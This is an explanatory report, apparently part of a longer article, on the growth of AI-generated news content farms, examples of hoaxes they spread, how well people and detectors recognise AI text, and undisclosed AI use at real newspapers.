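No fact-checker connects either rumour to CelebritiesDeaths.com or to an AI content farm. During the 2024 rumour, the president was out of sight and people with large followings were willing to speculate about him, neither of which was true for the April article.

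## How later AI content farms compare

NewsGuard kept counting after people stopped using the Biden article as an example, and its total rose from 49 sites to 3,006 in less than three years. The last column of the table is the average number of sites added per month since the previous count.

| Date | Sites identified | Added per month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 May 2023 | 49 | |
| 8 June 2023 | 150 | about 80 |
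| 4 June 2024 | 840 | about 58 |
| 11 November 2024 | 1,121 | about 53 |
| 12 March 2026 | 3,006 | about 118 |

The figure of 150 comes from NewsGuard's press release launching its tracking centre, and Puccetti and colleagues recorded the figure of 840. *Watch Out* (O'Connor, 2024) gives the November total, and NewsGuard announced the latest one with its new data feed.

The March 2026 announcement also put growth at 300 to 500 sites a month. That is several times the average in the table, so most of the acceleration must have come shortly before the announcement. If growth continued at even the lower rate, the list passed 5,000 sites by the middle of October 2026. But these figures measure how fast NewsGuard finds sites, which may be quite different from how fast people create them. The totals are also cumulative, so they may include sites that have since closed.

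NewsGuard's list seems to depend partly on which languages NewsGuard searches. It covered seven languages in May 2023, 12 in June and 16 by the following year. In March 2026 it still covered the same 16, although NewsGuard had added more than 2,000 sites in the meantime. The 16 did not include Polish, Hindi or Japanese, though AI content farms had probably appeared in those languages by then.

### Changes in method and definition

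NewsGuard has moved from phrase searches to Pangram, Pangram Labs' AI-text detector, which finds news sites where much of the text looks machine-written. Analysts then check the results and remove false positives. An operator who deleted every chatbot apology could have evaded the phrase searches for years, but would probably be caught quickly now. Some of the recent growth in the count therefore probably comes from older sites that the phrase searches missed, but it is impossible to tell how much without knowing when those sites started.

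The definition has loosened as well. In June 2023, the list was for sites "mostly or entirely produced by artificial intelligence" that ran with little or no human oversight. By November 2024, O’Connor was listing four criteria:

- AI produces a substantial portion of the site's content.
- The site publishes that content without significant human oversight.
- An average reader might assume that people wrote it.
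- The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

The March 2026 announcement drops the criterion on human oversight and keeps the other three. *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation* (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues), which NewsGuard updated five days later, still requires all four. Both give a total of 3,006 sites, so it is unclear which definition the listed sites meet.

Leaving out oversight makes sense for a list that starts from a detector, because Pangram can only estimate whether a model wrote the text. A refusal in the middle of an article is evidence both that a model wrote some of the text and that nobody read it before publication. But under the three criteria, a small publisher whose editor corrects every AI draft still runs an AI content farm if it never mentions the AI to readers. Under the four, it does not.

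Another count suggests that NewsGuard's total is still far too low. *He’s found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) describes one investigator's list of more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for 16 languages. The two lists may use different definitions, but a stricter definition would have to exclude most of the French sites to close the gap.

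Flynn and Fischer (2026), in *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization*, report figures from DoubleVerify, a company that measures online advertising. It found more than five times as many sites with low-quality AI content in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier. Traffic to these sites quadrupled, so the average site got fewer visits. Their pages requested 184 million ads in January 2026 and 834 million in September. DoubleVerify, like NewsGuard, sells to advertisers and benefits from their concern about these sites. Still, unlike a longer list of known sites, the rise in ad requests is direct evidence that the trade grew during 2026.

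### Signs of AI in later false stories

Later false stories from these sites were harder to recognise as AI-written than the Biden article. The November 2023 story about the suicide of Netanyahu's supposed psychiatrist, "Dr. Moshe Yatom", looked like a finished article, with a subheading, "Shocking Diary Entries", and a quote from a suicide note in which Yatom accused Netanyahu of a "waterfall of lies".

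Sadeghi (2023), in *AI-Generated Site Sparks Viral Hoax Claiming the Suicide of Netanyahu’s Purported Psychiatrist*, inferred the use of AI because the article closely resembled a satirical blog post from June 2010 and NewsGuard had already caught the site, Global Village Space, using AI to rewrite other outlets' journalism. McCarthy and Chopra mention that NewsGuard scanned the site for chatbot error messages, so the old method still helped to identify the publisher.

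Full Fact's *Claim Benjamin Netanyahu’s psychiatrist took his own life* traces the story to the same blog. Another post there describes the Israeli air force bombing "a flotilla of psychiatrists". Readers of the blog would probably have understood that the story was a joke, but Global Village Space published its version as news.

In October 2025, an AI content farm that NewsGuard calls "News 24" claimed that Coca-Cola would end its sponsorship of the Super Bowl if the Puerto Rican rapper Bad Bunny performed at half-time. Coca-Cola does not sponsor the Super Bowl. Briceño (2025), in *Coca-Cola doesn’t sponsor the Super Bowl and isn’t pulling money*, traced the earliest versions of the claim to an article published on 2 October on a site called News247. News247 may be the same site as "News 24" or a different one carrying the same text, since Briceño also found look-alike sites that had republished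 the article.

Briceño noticed that the article had no byline and gave no source for the chief executive's supposed quote. It also used words such as "ricocheted" and "parochialism", which Briceño treats as possible signs of AI. Those words are weak evidence on their own, because journalists use them too. NewsGuard's classification of "News 24" is stronger evidence, assuming it is based on Pangram's analysis of many articles on the site.

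### Motive

The Coca-Cola story was probably a deliberate lie for money. Schenk (2025), in *Coca-Cola CEO Did NOT Issue Super Bowl Sponsorship Ultimatum Over Bad Bunny*, found the same quote, word for word, attributed in other posts to Elon Musk, the US defence secretary Pete Hegseth and Art Rooney II, who runs the Pittsburgh Steelers. An honest mistake would not explain why one quote was attributed to four people. Duke (2025), in *Elon Musk Did NOT Threaten To End His Super Bowl Sponsorship*, attributes the Musk version to a network of clickbait sites and Facebook pages run from Vietnam to earn money from web traffic. The "News 24" article carried ads for Expedia, AT&T, YouTube and other well-known brands.

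The owner of CelebritiesDeaths.com presumably wanted advertising money as well, but may not have known what the site was publishing. The motive at Global Village Space is less certain. Sadeghi thinks other content farms noticed people searching for "Moshe Yatom" and copied the story to attract them. Several anonymous sites published obituaries of Yatom.

A year later, O'Connor called Global Village Space "an Iranian-backed AI-generated news site" and described its story as part of a broader media campaign. Sadeghi's original report does not support this. Iranian state television did promote the article, in weeks when it was portraying Netanyahu as mentally unstable. But Sadeghi found no other sign of a coordinated campaign, and nothing in the report connects the site's owner to Iran. An Iranian broadcaster using a Pakistani site's mistake would explain everything Sadeghi found.

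NewsGuard has linked 358 of the sites it classes as AI content farms to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation. These sites imitate local newspapers in the United States and Europe to spread false and misleading claims. Their motive is plainly political and any advertising income would be incidental, so a count of content farms in the ordinary sense, sites run for advertising money, would have to exclude them. If all 358 are on the main list, they make up about 12% of it.

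### Spread

The psychiatrist story appears to have spread much more widely than the Biden article, although the individual posts that Sadeghi cites had modest audiences. A TikTok video with an AI-generated presenter got more than 19,000 views, and a post by Jawhar Sircar, a member of the Indian parliament, got 6,000. The story got a bigger boost from Iranian television, where the host Mohammadreza Shahbazi told viewers to read the rest on Global Village Space. Two days after publication, the article was the top Google result for the psychiatrist's name.

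AI was not needed for the joke to be mistaken for news. In June 2010, the Iranian news agency Fars reported the same suicide as fact, citing the satirical blog directly. AI gave the joke a new date and the look of a news report, at a time when the war in Gaza had renewed interest in it.

ChatGPT also repeated the story when NewsGuard asked it who Moshe Yatom was. It described his death as real and cited an article on CountyLocalNews.com, the site from the original 49 that had published a chatbot's refusal as a headline. Harrison Dupré had worried about this in May 2023.

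The Coca-Cola story spread through Facebook, X, TikTok and Instagram. Some posts showed people pouring Coca-Cola down the drain, so at least a few of them seem to have believed it. NewsGuard also cites a site called CitizenWatchReport, which claimed that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large American social media accounts then shared it. In each of these cases, the story began on an obscure site, and somebody with an audience had to spread it to the public.

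A chatbot can now help spread a site's content. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) describes sites of unknown origin that promoted candidates in important races for the US House of Representatives. ChatGPT drew on these sites in its answers, while Google's products avoided promoting them. The tactic would work equally well with articles written by people.

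### How well people and software recognise AI text

When a page contains no refusal, readers have to judge it by the writing, and they found this hard even when the models were much weaker. Puccetti and colleagues published their experiment in 2024, using the first version of Llama, a language model that Meta released in early 2023 and trained mostly on English. They fine-tuned the model, or trained it further, on 40,000 Italian news articles, and estimated that repeating one of their training runs would cost as little as $100. O'Connor mentions that a NewsGuard analyst set up a complete AI content farm for the same amount.

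The researchers then showed 93 native Italian speakers pieces of text, each with a continuation, and asked whether a machine had written the continuation. People had written half of the continuations. Five participants rated each one on a five-point scale, and an average above 3 counted as a verdict of "machine". For the largest fine-tuned model, the verdicts were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For the same model before fine-tuning, they were right 74% of the time, partly because the untuned models sometimes slipped into English mid-text.

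Ordinary readers would probably have scored lower than 64%. The participants knew they were looking for machine-written text, and the average of five opinions is usually more reliable than one. Newer models also write better Italian than the first Llama did.

Software was better than people at detecting generated text. One method reached about 80%, and classifiers trained on 8,000 labelled examples reached 84% to 92%. But the first method required access to the model that had written the text, and most of the classifiers did little better than chance when trained on only 2,000 examples. Puccetti and colleagues concluded that there was no practical way to detect news content farms in the wild.

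That conclusion is out of date. Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026), in *Synthetic Sources*, tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 texts by people and 200 by AI. Both tools classified all 400 correctly, without access to the models that generated the AI texts. They did worse on recent articles from real sites. In a sample of 15 articles from each of seven sites that journalists and experts had identified as AI-written, each tool classified about 30% as human. The true error rate may be lower, because people could have written some of those articles.

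Missing three in ten AI-written articles is a serious weakness in a detector used to judge a single article, but it matters much less for compiling a list of sites. The detector would still flag about 14 of every 20 articles on a fully automated site, unless the operator's model or prompt regularly gets past it.

Some detection tools also remain poor outside English. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* that Binoculars, an open detector, caught only about 15% of the AI-written text in a multilingual test, so they used it only on pages with English text.

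### AI text on the wider web

Visokay and colleagues measured how much of the whole web contains AI-written text. They sampled 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, covering January 2019 to August 2026. They ran AI-text detectors on the pages and corrected the results for the detectors' errors, partly by checking how often they flagged pages from before 2022, when there was very little AI text. In August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and has grown by 8.1 points a year since.

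Most of this text has nothing to do with content farms. The sample includes any page with at least 500 characters of text, and AI text is most common in the least-linked parts of the web, which include sites for dog-walking services, hair salons and a Swedish rabbit breeder. A salon's list of services polished by a chatbot counts toward the 24% as much as a fabricated news story does.

The distribution is still relevant to content farms. AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites and 11.6% on the most-linked ones, and the two least-linked groups accounted for about four-fifths of the total increase. Hanley and Durumeric had found a similar pattern among news sites by May 2023.

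AI search engines send people to some of these obscure pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, and collected the sources cited in the answers. They could extract the text of 19,154 sources, and Pangram classified about 16% of them as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. Since the detector misses some AI text, the researchers treat 16% as a minimum. The 25 most-cited websites supplied almost a quarter of all citations but only 2.9% of the AI-generated sources. As with the web study, the AI-generated sources can be any kind of page, so content farms may account for only a small part of them.

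### Undisclosed AI at real newspapers

Real newspapers publish AI-written text too. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) ran the AI detector Pangram on 186,507 articles that 1,528 newspapers had published online between June and September 2025. Pangram labelled 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mixture of human and AI writing, or about 9% together. Max Spero, the chief executive of Pangram Labs, co-wrote the paper, but the detector's known error rate is much too low to explain the result. It flagged five of 5,029 opinion articles published before December 2022, almost all of which predate ChatGPT.

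The rate was 9.3% at papers with a circulation below 100,000 and 1.7% at larger ones. Weather reports had the highest rate of any topic. Russell and colleagues also checked 200 flagged articles, each from a different newspaper, and found that only seven disclosed AI use. In a separate check of 100 articles labelled AI-generated and 100 labelled human-written, 41 of the AI articles contained at least one made-up claim, compared with five of the human ones.

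Those findings reflect badly on newspapers, but they do not make the newspapers content farms. A reporter may have gathered the facts for a "mixed" article and used a chatbot only to tidy the prose. Even an article written entirely by a model may appear in a paper with reporters, an editor and a local reputation to protect. Like a content farm, such a paper does not tell readers that it uses AI, so it could qualify for NewsGuard's list under the looser definition if it relied heavily on AI.

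Some publications are hard to place on either side. Russell and colleagues found that one title in their sample, the *Argonaut*, was entirely AI-generated and credited its articles to reporters who appear not to exist. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, which bought failing news sites and turned them into AI content farms. Readers who had trusted one of those sites for years would have had little reason to suspect the change. The company stopped publishing, at least temporarily, in September 2026 after Futurism investigated it.
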